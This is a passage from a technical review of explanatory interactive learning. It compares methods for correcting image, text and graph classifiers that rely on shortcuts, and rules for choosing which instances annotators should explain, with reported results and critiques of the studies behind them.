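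Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue for pointing out the right reason instead of the wrong ones. They say this is much easier than listing every wrong reason a model might find, and that a model that avoids one wrong reason may simply learn another. They also give two reasons why penalties often work badly: the explanation may not accurately show what the model relies on, and the two parts of the loss can pull the parameters in opposite directions, so that training slows down or settles on a poor solution.

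Their own method separates the two aims. It adds a mapping layer between the part of an image network that extracts features and the part that assigns the label. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the whole network on the labels as usual. The second blanks out everything in the image except the region marked as the reason, extracts features from what is left, and adjusts only the mapping layer so that the features of the full image become more like those of the marked region.

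Tao and Shokri trained 30 networks for each setting, many of them on very few images. In one task, the networks had to distinguish simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads. The marked region was a corner of the triangle or an arc of the circle. To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers removed the bodies from the test drawings, leaving only triangles and circles. This test did not rely on heat maps.

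| Training drawings | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

Training with the gradient penalty gave nearly the same results as training on labels alone. After training on 100 drawings, pairs of two-step networks gave the same answer on 92% of test images on average, compared with 59% for pairs trained only on labels. In further tests, the researchers added coloured or plain squares that correlated with the class, and the two-step networks were the most accurate on test images without the squares.

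These results don't show which marks an annotator should make, since the two-step method differs from the penalty in its training procedure as well as its feedback. The drawings are also very simple, and the advantage disappeared with 1,000 of them when one class made up only 10% of the training set. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot make a model use only the right reasons. Still, their result is compatible with the gain that Ross and colleagues obtained on digits. The digits had one known shortcut that misled the network badly, so penalising it helped a great deal. With 50 drawings and no planted shortcut, a network could learn many different wrong rules, and marking the right one excludes far more of them than penalising a single wrong one.

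### Corrections to concepts

Some reasons can't be told apart by their location in the picture. Teso and colleagues give the example of a heat map that highlights a red sports car. The model might be relying on the fact that the object is a car, that it is a sports car, or that it is red. An annotator who objects only to the colour can't express this by marking pixels, because all three reasons correspond to the same pixels.

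Concept-based models can avoid this problem. They first turn the input into a short list of concepts that people can understand, such as "red" or "has wheels", and then compute the label from those concepts, usually as a weighted sum. The annotator can then reject "red" and leave "car" alone. This correction also applies to every picture in which the concept occurs, whereas a mask applies to only one. Teso and colleagues describe an experiment by Stammer and others (2021) in which corrections at the level of the raw image failed to remove a shortcut, but corrections written as logical statements about objects succeeded.

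The annotator now has to decide which stage to correct. The first may have learned a bad concept, or the second may give a sound concept too much weight, and these faults need different corrections. Someone also has to find a suitable set of concepts, which Teso and colleagues consider the main challenge, and the relevant ones may not be obvious.

### Generated counterexamples

The counterexamples in CAIPI have the same limitation as masks, since they alter only what the annotator has marked. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) instead has an image generator first alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A "teacher", which can be a person or a program, then compares the two pictures and judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If not, the classifier has responded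 to something irrelevant, and the new picture joins the training data with its original label. For the tagged horse, the generator might remove the tag. The annotator would see that the animal was still a horse and would not have to mark anything.

Their most realistic case involves a shortcut that no mask could capture. The task was to classify follicles, the structures that surround egg cells, in microscope images of rat ovaries. The class depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but roughly four in five growing follicles were large and a similar share of the earlier, "primordial" ones were small. A classifier could therefore do well using size alone. Before correction, the generator changed the classifier's answer by changing the follicle's size, but afterwards it had to change the inner cells.

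The researchers tested the method on five datasets and measured average accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the shortcut). For the first four datasets, they used 1,000 images and made the shortcut almost perfectly correlated with the label. The table compares their method with RR-ClArC, a recent penalty-based method, which also received labels marking which images contained the shortcut.

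| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells; hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type; size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Most of the experiments used an "oracle" as the teacher, a second network trained on data without the shortcut. This makes the results repeatable, but anyone who had such data could train the classifier on it directly, so for practical use it matters whether other teachers also work. The researchers tested four teachers for one round each on the squares, with a weaker shortcut. The oracle improved the classifier most, but a human teacher and a program that checked changes against a mask of the relevant region also improved it. A teacher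 that accepted or rejected pictures at random reduced the classifier to chance, so the gain came from correct judgements rather than from simply adding new pictures.

The method can also show when to stop without relying on ordinary accuracy. Bender and colleagues generate altered versions of the validation images and count the share in which the relevant feature has really changed. This share should rise as the classifier stops using the shortcut, even if the validation images also contain the shortcut. However, the share's reliability depends on the quality of the generator. Some generators favour changes to a few pixels, for example, and so may never alter a large background that the classifier relies on. With one older generator, ACE, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%, and with another, DiME, accuracy on the cancer images fell from 55.3% to 48.4%.

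### When the explanation does not match the model

An annotator who corrects an explanation assumes that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. If it is unfaithful, the annotator may correct a fault that exists only in the explanation, and Teso and colleagues warn that this wastes the annotator's effort and gives the model no useful information. A worse error occurs when the explanation leaves out a feature the model uses, such as a watermark, and the annotator therefore approves a prediction that depends on it.

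A penalty can also remove a shortcut from the explanation but leave it in the model. Suppose one unit inside a network switches from 0 to 1 when the corner of the picture is brighter than a threshold, and the network uses this unit to recognise horses. When there is a bright tag in the corner, a tiny change in brightness does not change the unit's output. The input gradient at the tag is therefore practically zero, and so is the penalty in Ross and colleagues' loss. Yet cutting out the tag would switch the unit off and change the prediction.

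Ross and colleagues describe input gradients as necessarily faithful to the model, which is true for very small changes to the input. They call gradients first-order explanations for that reason. But annotators want to know what would happen if the tag were removed, which is a large change. Teso and colleagues note that some other gradient-based methods ignore information in the top layers of a network.

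This problem affects counterexamples less during training. A copy of the picture without the tag, labelled "horse", directly contradicts the switching unit, whatever the gradient is. But CAIPI makes that copy only if LIME's explanation includes the tag and the annotator sees it, so an unfaithful explanation can still prevent the correction.

Accuracy on images where the shortcut is missing or altered is therefore better evidence that a penalty has worked than an improved explanation is. The tests on digits, clothing and bodiless foxes all measure this accuracy. In practice, an annotator may not have such images, and making them requires knowing what the shortcut is.

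### Models whose explanations are part of the prediction

One response is to abandon the separate explainer. Teso, in *CALIMOCHO*, a program that accompanies a 2019 workshop paper, applied explanatory active learning to self-explaining neural networks, a type of concept-based model that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had introduced in 2018. In its basic form, such a network computes the score for a class as

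$$f(x) = \sum_j \theta_j(x)\, c_j(x),$$

where $c_j(x)$ measures how strongly concept $j$ is present in the input $x$, and $\theta_j(x)$ is the weight that the network gives to the concept for this input. The explanation consists of the weights $\theta_j(x)$. Since the network multiplies these same weights by the concepts to get its score, the explanation can't disagree with the sum. If the annotator marks a concept as irrelevant, training can push its weight towards zero, which removes that concept's contribution to the score.

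The guarantee covers only this last step. A review of the original method on CREATIS-MYRIAD (2023), a medical imaging group's site, points out that the parts that extract the concepts and set the weights both remain black boxes. A concept that looks like "horse's body" could respond partly to the tag. The annotator would then approve the concept, and the shortcut would stay. The shortcut could also work through the weights, because they depend on the whole input. The network could give "horse's body" a larger weight whenever it detects a tag, without any concept for the tag appearing in the explanation.

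The experiments, which Teso describes as preliminary, use the synthetic colors data and do not test either possibility on realistic images. Teso and colleagues add that the method takes the concepts as given and fixed, so an annotator can correct the weights but not a concept that encodes the shortcut.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) develops the same idea. It argues that most existing explanation methods only loosely reflect how a model makes its predictions, and proposes networks called PiNets. For each input, a PiNet's prediction is a linear function of a set of features, so a person can see how much each feature contributed. In tests on image classification and segmentation, the explanations were faithful by several criteria. But the features can come from any feature space, including one that another network has learned, and a learned feature can contain a shortcut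 just as a concept can.

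## Scoring instances by their explanations

CAIPI explains an instance only after selecting it, so its explanations can't help it find the watermarked horse. A learner could instead explain every instance in the pool and use the explanations to choose its queries. LIME is too slow for this, but at the speed Ross and colleagues measured, computing input gradients for 10,000 instances takes less than half a second. Researchers have proposed several query rules that reduce each explanation to a single number and rank the pool by it.

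Two studies that compared such rules favour opposite choices. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, got their best results by querying texts in which no word stood out in the explanation. Younesian and colleagues, in their work on XIGL, recommend querying instances whose explanation is concentrated on a few parts of the input. In both studies the pool already has correct labels, so annotators correct only the explanations. A developer who suspects that a labelled dataset contains a shortcut might be in this position.

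### Turning an explanation into a score

XIGL works on graph neural networks, which classify graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. As a baseline, Younesian and colleagues use label entropy, the usual form of uncertainty sampling. Their own rules apply entropy to the explanation instead. For each node $j$ of a graph $x$ they compute an input gradient $s_j$, the sensitivity of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, to that node. They then convert the gradients of all $n$ nodes into positive shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy of those shares:

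$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad E(x) = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log a_j$$

Dividing by $\log n$ makes graphs of different sizes comparable. $E(x)$ is 1 when all nodes have equal shares and approaches 0 as one node's share approaches 1. Maximum explanation entropy queries the graph with the highest $E(x)$, and minimum explanation entropy queries the graph with the lowest.

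Joshi and colleagues worked with text. Their explanations give each token (a word or part of a word) an importance score $r_j$ between 0 and 1. They take the set $T$ of tokens whose scores are in the top few percent for that text, and average them:

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} r_j$$

The "lowest importance scores" rule queries the texts with the smallest $m(x)$, and the "highest importance scores" rule queries those with the largest. Joshi and colleagues describe the lowest-scores rule as similar to choosing the highest explanation entropy. The similarity is loose because importance scores don't have to add up to 1. If one text has four tokens that each score 0.9 and another has four that each score 0.1, the scores are spread equally evenly in both, but only the second text has a low average.

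### Why diffuse or concentrated explanations might matter

A diffuse explanation, in which no part stands out, suggests that the model has no clear reason for its prediction. Training it on the correct reason should therefore improve it a great deal. Uncertainty sampling applies the same logic to labels.

The argument for concentrated explanations starts from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first. A shortcut is often simpler than the feature that determines the label. A network can detect a small tag in a corner more easily than learn the shape of a horse. Younesian and colleagues reason that a network may therefore fit the shortcut early and produce very confident explanations that point to it, so a concentrated explanation would be a warning sign.

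The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the rules can differ. A classifier has scored three pictures, each divided into four patches. Picture A is the watermarked horse, with the watermark in its first patch. Each attribution is a patch's share of the explanation.

| Picture | Label probabilities | Attributions | Label entropy (bits) | Explanation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
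| A | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Label entropy and maximum explanation entropy both pick B, while minimum explanation entropy picks A, where an annotator would see the watermark. If the importance rules use only the top patch of each picture, the lowest-importance rule picks B and the highest-importance rule picks A. Querying the most confident prediction would also pick A, without computing any explanation.

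Suppose a fourth picture, D, has a faint watermark repeated across the whole image. The classifier is again 98% confident, and it relies on the watermark equally in all four patches, so the explanation entropy is 1.00. Minimum explanation entropy therefore ranks D last, although D's prediction depends on a shortcut just as much as A's does. Label entropy also misses D, because the classifier is confident. Maximum explanation entropy ranks D level with B, but only because the watermark covers the whole image.

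The same problem can arise in one of the datasets that Younesian and colleagues used, where each training graph contains between 1 and 25 shortcut nodes. If a network relies equally on 25 shortcut nodes in a 50-node graph and ignores the rest, the explanation entropy is $\log 25 / \log 50 = 0.82$. If it correctly relies on a pattern of five relevant nodes, again equally, the entropy is 0.41. Selecting by minimum explanation entropy would therefore query the graph with the correct explanation first.

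None of these scores measures whether a reason is wrong. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which parts they belong to. If the 0.94 in picture A belonged to a patch showing the horse's head, the explanation entropy would still be 0.21 and the rule would still query the picture, even though the annotator would find nothing to correct.

The table also takes the shares as given instead of computing them with the formula for $a_j$. That formula uses the same gradients $s_j$ as Ross and colleagues' penalty, and in a two-class logistic model these vanish at 50% confidence. All the shares are then equal, however unequal the model's weights. So in such a model, choosing instances with maximum explanation entropy favours uncertain predictions, much as label entropy does, and choosing those with minimum explanation entropy favours confident ones.

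The sign of a gradient also affects the entropy. Gradients of 5, 0, 0 and 0 give an explanation entropy of 0.09, but gradients of −5, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.80, because the exponential turns a large negative number into a tiny share. The model is equally sensitive to the first feature in both cases, so with the formula as written, a shortcut with a strongly negative gradient could make an explanation look diffuse.

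### Choosing which reviews to highlight

Joshi and colleagues compared five rules for choosing training texts on which to collect people's reasons. The texts were short film reviews from SST, a standard collection, and the model, BigBird-Base, had to classify them as positive or negative. A correction consisted of the words that people had highlighted as supporting the label. These highlights were already in the data, so no annotator took part in the comparison.

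The researchers first trained the model on labels alone and used it to score all the training texts. They then selected 5%, 15% or 50% of the texts in a single round and trained a model with an added penalty for differences between its explanations of these texts and the highlighted words. They computed the explanations by multiplying each input gradient by the input. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

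Besides random selection and the two importance rules, they tested lowest confidence and highest confidence, which rank texts by the probability the model gives to the correct label. Lowest confidence therefore favours texts that the model gets badly wrong, unlike uncertainty sampling, which favours those on which it is undecided.

Accuracy on SST was usually close to 94% whichever rule the researchers used, so they looked mainly at other datasets. The table gives accuracy on Movies, a collection of longer film reviews, with standard deviations across the three seeds.

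| Rule | 5% of texts | 15% of texts | 50% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.4 ± 2.5 | 86.2 ± 2.9 | 89.8 ± 5.7 |
| Lowest confidence | 93.2 ± 1.3 | 83.7 ± 14.0 | 76.7 ± 19.1 |
| Highest confidence | 91.3 ± 3.1 | 91.3 ± 5.1 | 91.0 ± 6.5 |
| Lowest importance scores | 96.5 ± 1.5 | 95.3 ± 1.3 | 93.5 ± 0.9 |
| Highest importance scores | 92.0 ± 4.6 | 93.5 ± 3.1 | 93.7 ± 1.9 |

The model scored 89.8% without highlights and 95.5% with highlights on every text. It scored 96.5% with highlights on only the 5% of texts with the lowest importance scores, or roughly 350 texts. This selection rule also came first at budgets of 5% and 15% on two other unseen datasets, Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews.

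Joshi and colleagues conclude that lowest importance scores did best overall, across all datasets and budgets. At the 50% budget, however, highest confidence led on Amazon and Yelp, and highest importance scores led narrowly on Movies.

Lowest confidence gave erratic results. At 50%, its accuracy fell below 80% on all three unseen datasets, with standard deviations of about 20 points or more, and it dropped to 87% even on SST. This may be because the texts a model gets most badly wrong include mislabelled and unusual ones, whose highlighted words are a poor guide to other texts.

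The researchers also used contrast sets, in which people had edited film reviews to change their meaning. They measured the share of cases in which the model classified the original and every edited version correctly. This is a harder test for a model that relies on a shortcut, since an edit can change the label and leave the shortcut in place. Selecting the instances with the lowest importance scores gave the best results at all three budgets, with 81.6% at the smallest, compared with 76.1% for random selection and 73.9% for the model without highlights.

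The rule had no such advantage on functional tests, which are artificial sentences written to check particular abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors. No rule was consistently best on these tests. At all three budgets, the models did no better than one trained on labels alone, and highlights helped only when every text had them.

Highlighting more texts often gave worse results. Across the five rules and three unseen datasets, accuracy was higher with 5% of the texts highlighted than with 50% in 11 of 15 comparisons, and one was a tie. Joshi and colleagues call this counterintuitive. A small budget may have done so well partly because they filled at least a third of every training batch with highlighted texts. With a budget of 5%, the model therefore saw each highlighted text several times as often as it otherwise would have. But this doesn't explain why accuracy fell as the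 budget grew and then recovered when every text had highlights. Random variation may explain much of the pattern.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) give an idea of how large that variation is in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, where they trained the same kind of model on SST with 15 seeds per setting. On Movies, the model trained on labels alone had an average F1 score of 91.0, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Changing the random seed alone therefore produced differences as large as the four points between lowest importance scores and random selection. When they added highlights on every text, using the same type of explanation as Joshi and colleagues, the average was 91.1, a gain of 0.1 points compared with nearly six in the earlier study.

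Ferreira and colleagues also doubt that better accuracy on unseen datasets comes from better reasons. Guiding the model through its top attention layer, another source of explanations, raised the Movies score to 93.1. But other explanation methods showed that the same model relied on the highlighted words hardly any more than before. The score rose largely because fewer runs went badly wrong. When they forced the gradient-based explanations to match the highlights closely, the Movies score fell to 75.8. So even if choosing texts by lowest importance scores improves accuracy on unseen datasets, this is weak evidence that the rule finds texts where the model's reasons are wrong.

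### Choosing graphs with a planted shortcut

Younesian and colleagues tested their rules on data with known shortcuts. The first dataset, ER-color, has 1,000 graphs, each with 50 randomly connected nodes in five colours and an attached pattern of nodes that determines the graph's class. In the training graphs, one class also has purple nodes and the other has cyan nodes. The researchers made this signal 100 times as strong as that of the ordinary colours. The test graphs have no purple or cyan nodes, so a network that relies on them has an accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing.

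The second dataset, CPatchMNIST, consists of handwritten digits. Each node is a small region of the image, and two regions at opposite corners have a colour that matches the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. There are ten digits, so random guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

The simulated annotator marks each node of a queried graph as relevant ($e_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($e_j = 0$). Training then minimises the following loss, in which $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual classification term:

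$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The fraction is the share of the total squared gradient that falls on irrelevant nodes. A network can reduce a simple gradient penalty by shrinking all its gradients, including those on relevant nodes. Shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change the fraction, because the denominator shrinks in proportion. For example, if irrelevant nodes have three quarters of the squared gradient, halving every gradient leaves the fraction at 0.75.

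Unlike Joshi and colleagues, who chose all their texts at once, Younesian and colleagues queried in rounds. They started with 10 corrected graphs, then added 5 per round for 20 rounds on ER-color and 50 per round for 10 rounds on CPatchMNIST. After each round they fine-tuned the network and rescored the remaining graphs. They tested four common types of graph network with five seeds each. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

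| Dataset and network | Random | Label entropy | Maximum explanation entropy | Minimum explanation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-color, GCN | 58.1 ± 21.1 | 54.7 ± 10.0 | 59.9 ± 20.4 | 64.0 ± 13.9 |
| ER-color, GIN | 68.8 ± 22.9 | 63.9 ± 12.4 | 66.7 ± 27.1 | 66.9 ± 19.5 |
| ER-color, GraphSAGE | 59.9 ± 16.7 | 73.2 ± 23.7 | 55.2 ± 7.5 | 56.3 ± 11.9 |
| ER-color, GAT | 52.7 ± 14.1 | 60.4 ± 22.1 | 53.9 ± 9.8 | 50.1 ± 1.8 |
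| CPatchMNIST, GCN | 26.5 ± 3.5 | 22.6 ± 6.2 | 28.2 ± 2.1 | 28.8 ± 0.7 |
| CPatchMNIST, GIN | 32.7 ± 2.8 | 25.5 ± 3.9 | 30.9 ± 2.6 | 27.8 ± 2.8 |
| CPatchMNIST, GraphSAGE | 25.9 ± 2.3 | 22.6 ± 8.5 | 26.4 ± 5.3 | 28.3 ± 3.9 |
| CPatchMNIST, GAT | 26.9 ± 2.3 | 26.6 ± 1.2 | 29.2 ± 11.6 | 28.6 ± 5.9 |

Choosing queries actively beat random sampling in 11 of the table's 24 comparisons. Minimum explanation entropy did better than random sampling in four of the eight rows, maximum explanation entropy in five, and label entropy in two. These results give little support to Younesian and colleagues' statements that active selection "generally outperforms random sampling in most settings" and that minimum explanation entropy is the most consistently strong rule.

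The averages are just as close. Across the four networks on ER-color, random sampling averaged 59.9%, maximum explanation entropy 58.9% and minimum explanation entropy 59.3%. On CPatchMNIST, the three averages were 28.0%, 28.7% and 28.3%. Label entropy had the best average on ER-color, at 63.0%, and the worst on CPatchMNIST, at 24.3%. Both explanation rules beat label entropy with every network on CPatchMNIST, as the researchers say, but random sampling did too.

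Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. With GCN on ER-color, minimum explanation entropy led random sampling by six points, but the standard deviations were 14 and 21 points. The clearest difference between these two rules was with GIN on CPatchMNIST, where random sampling led by five points and the standard deviations were under three. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and the penalty strength $\lambda$ separately for each rule, so some of the differences may come from the tuning.

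The design of the datasets may explain why random sampling did so well. All the training graphs contain the shortcut, so almost any query can expose a network's reliance on it. The researchers varied the number of shortcut nodes in ER-color to make some graphs more informative than others, but every graph has at least one. Careful selection should matter more when few instances contain the shortcut, as with the source tags in PASCAL VOC. Younesian and colleagues also observed that the gaps between rules largely disappeared with a large budget, since a large random sample includes most of the informative instances.

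### Why the studies point in opposite directions

A concentrated explanation probably meant something different in each study. Joshi and colleagues used reviews without a planted shortcut and a language model that already had a good grasp of English. If such a model bases its prediction on one or two words, those are likely to be words that people would highlight too, such as "wonderful" or "dull". Highlights should help more when the model finds no clear evidence in a text. In the graph data, the easiest pattern to learn was a shortcut that the researchers had deliberately made strong, so a concentrated explanation was more likely to point to a wrong reason.

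If this is correct, choosing between the rules requires guessing what the annotator is supposed to find out. A developer who suspects that the model relies on a small, simple shortcut has reason to use minimum explanation entropy, while one who thinks the model has learned too little has reason to query instances with diffuse explanations. The experiments don't settle the matter. The contrast may be partly due to chance, and in the graph study maximum explanation entropy did about as well as minimum explanation entropy. Neither study reports how many of its queries exposed a wrong reason, which would test a query rule more directly than final accuracy does.

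There is some separate evidence that confident predictions are good candidates for explanation corrections. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify people in photographs as male or female, a task in which networks often rely on the background. They compared uncertainty sampling with a rule that selects correct predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Instead of using an annotator, they used an outline of the person in each photograph and treated everything outside it as irrelevant. They tried counterexamples, a gradient penalty and a combination of the two.

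In all 11 pairs of settings that differed only in the selection rule, explanations overlapped more with the person when the queries were confident predictions rather than uncertain ones. The overlap score was 0.32 before any correction. With five counterexamples per photograph, it rose to 0.50 for confident predictions and fell to 0.23 for uncertain ones. Satriani and colleagues conclude that confident predictions are more useful here, the opposite of what researchers usually find in active learning.

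The accuracy results were less clear. When the researchers used counterexamples alone, uncertainty sampling was more accurate in all three pairs, including 71% to 66% with five counterexamples. Selecting confident predictions gave higher accuracy in the other eight pairs. The uncorrected network scored 75%, higher than all but two of the 22 corrected versions. As with the sugar beet leaves, some loss of accuracy is expected if the test photographs contained the same background cues. But the study used only one dataset of 1,830 photographs, and the researchers did not report how much the results varied between runs. The study also shows that a simple confidence threshold may achieve some of what minimum explanation entropy is meant to achieve.

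### Comparing explanations with the right reason

A score can measure whether a reason is wrong if it includes information about the right one. Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, do this for medical images on which experts have already marked the diagnostic region, such as a tumour. Their score combines label entropy with the mismatch between a Grad-CAM heat map and the expert's region:

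$$\text{Score}(x) = \lambda\,H(x) + (1-\lambda)\,D(x), \qquad D(x) = 1 - \frac{2\,|M \cap R|}{|M| + |R|}$$

$H(x)$ is the label entropy, $M$ is the heat map, $R$ is the expert's region, and $\lambda$ here sets the balance between the two parts of the score. The mismatch $D(x)$ is 0 if the heat map and the region coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. A confident prediction that relies on a watermark therefore gets a high $D(x)$, whether the watermark is small or covers the whole background. The score still depends on the heat map being faithful to the model.

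The rule did much better than random sampling in tests. The researchers began with 150 images, added 60 in each of seven rounds, and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Task | Random | Entropy and mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (BraTS) | 58.0% | 77.2% |
| Findings in chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 45.5% | 52.4% |
| Signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays (SIIM-COVID) | 38.3% | 52.7% |

*Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, uses the same score and reports 76.9% against 56.5% for random sampling in five runs on BraTS. The two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence, because they give identical accuracies for the rule on both X-ray datasets even though one used 570 images and the other 680.

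The main drawback is that the rule needs an expert's region for every image in the pool before it can choose any, so it can't reduce the number of explanation corrections that experts have to provide. Wang and colleagues recommend it for selecting training images from collections that experts have already annotated. The results in both papers also don't show how much the mismatch contributes, because their tables compare the rule only with random sampling, not with label entropy. Uddin and colleagues state that neither entropy nor mismatch is enough alone, but the values of $\lambda$ they list run from 0.3 to 0.9, which excludes both pure entropy and pure mismatch. Wang and colleagues also report that a balance worked best, but they don't give separate figures for the two parts.

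Adding the two parts also means that an uncertain prediction can still outrank a confident one with a worse explanation. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the model labels the watermarked horse with 98% confidence, but its heat map misses the animal completely. The label entropy is 0.14 bits and the mismatch is 1, so the score is 0.57. A blurred picture with 60% confidence and a mismatch of only 0.5 scores 0.74, so the annotator sees it first.

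Something similar seems to have happened with an X-ray that Uddin and colleagues present as an example of a confident prediction with a wrong reason. Its score was 1.019. Since the mismatch can't exceed 1, the label entropy must have been at least 1.03 to produce that score. With three classes, the model was therefore at most about 76% sure of its answer. A lower $\lambda$ would favour confident predictions more strongly, as would considering only predictions above a confidence threshold and ranking them by mismatch.

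An older method uses people's reasons without requiring them for the whole pool. In *Active Learning++* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), the learner trains a committee of models and queries instances on which they disagree. After each query, the annotator ranks the input features by importance, and the learner compares this ranking with each model's explanation of the same instance. When choosing the next query, it gives more weight to the models whose explanations agree with the ranking.

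Ghai and colleagues tested this on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The committee had ten logistic regression models, and a model trained on all the training data stood in for the annotator. Over 125 queries, the weighted committee had an average F1 score of 0.594, compared with 0.568 for an ordinary committee. It reached a score of 0.54 after about 12 queries, while the ordinary committee needed about 26.

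The data had no planted shortcut, and the simulated annotator was a model that could have learned one itself. The method also needs at least some models in the committee to have better reasons. If all the models trained on pictures in which the same watermark indicated a horse, they might all rely on it. They would then agree on the watermarked pictures, and changing their weights would not create the disagreement needed to query one.

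## Choosing a set of instances that covers the model's different reasons

A rule that scores each instance separately can use all of an annotator's time on one reason. If twenty horse pictures carry the same watermark, their explanations look alike and get similar scores, so minimum explanation entropy may rank all twenty at the top. An annotator with time for ten explanations then sees the watermark ten times and never learns that the model also relies on hurdles. Choosing the ten as a set can avoid this, because each instance's value then depends on the others chosen.

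### Covering the features a model uses

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind, SP-LIME, in the paper that introduced LIME. The letters SP stand for "submodular pick". The rule first explains every instance with LIME and collects the weights in a matrix $W$, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature, such as a word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of instance $i$, or 0 if the explanation leaves the feature out. The importance $I_j$ of a feature is the square root of its column sum, and the coverage $c(V)$ of a set of instances $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

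$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i} W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\big]\; I_j$$

$\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. The square root narrows the gap between common and rare features. For example, a word that appears in 100 explanations is ten times as important as a word that appears in one with the same weight.

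The aim is to find the set within the budget that has the highest coverage. There are more than $10^{19}$ ways to choose ten documents from 400, which is too many to try, so SP-LIME adds one instance at a time, always the one that raises coverage most.

Suppose there are four documents and the annotator has time for two. All the weights are 1. Feature 2 appears in three explanations, so its importance is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, and every other feature has an importance of 1.

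| Document | Features in its explanation | Coverage alone | Gain once document 1 is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2.73 | – |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Documents 1 and 2 tie, and the rule takes document 1 because it comes first. Document 4 then adds the most coverage, since neither of its features is in document 1. Together the two documents cover 4.73 of a possible 5.73. Ranking the documents by individual coverage would instead select documents 1 and 2, which jointly cover only 3.73. The annotator would then see feature 2 twice and never see features 4 and 5.

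Coverage is submodular, meaning the gain from adding a document never grows as the set gets larger. Document 2, for example, would add 2.73 to coverage at the start but 1.00 after the first pick. For coverage functions like this one, the greedy method reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest coverage possible with the same budget, and in the example it finds the best pair.

SP-LIME does not use the model's confidence, so it can select the confident predictions that uncertainty sampling avoids. It also counts a feature as covered even if the feature's weight is tiny. A picture in which the watermark has a weight of 0.002 covers the watermark as well as one with a weight of 0.9, although an annotator could easily overlook it in the first picture.

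### Coverage compared with a random pick

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the rule with random selection of instances in three experiments. The first used a simulated user and product reviews with ten artificial features added. In the training and validation data, each of these features appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. The user had to choose between two classifiers whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. It counted each classifier's predictions that depended on artificial features shown in the explanations, and chose the classifier with fewer. Over 800 runs, it chose correctly more often with SP-LIME than with random instances, especially when given only a few explanations.

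The second experiment asked people recruited online to make a similar choice. One classifier had been trained on the original newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, and the other on a cleaned version with many of the words that do not generalise removed. The original classifier scored higher on newsgroup test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Each person saw explanations for six posts. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text, 89% chose the better classifier when SP-LIME selected the posts, and 75% did when the posts were random.

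In the third experiment, people improved the worse classifier by striking out words, which the researchers then deleted from all the training posts. Each person saw ten explanations of ten words each. After three rounds with different people, they had removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the posts and 157 when the posts were random, and the classifiers from the SP-LIME group were more accurate on the web pages. This result is the most relevant to explanation corrections because the choice of posts affected both what people corrected and the model's accuracy afterward.

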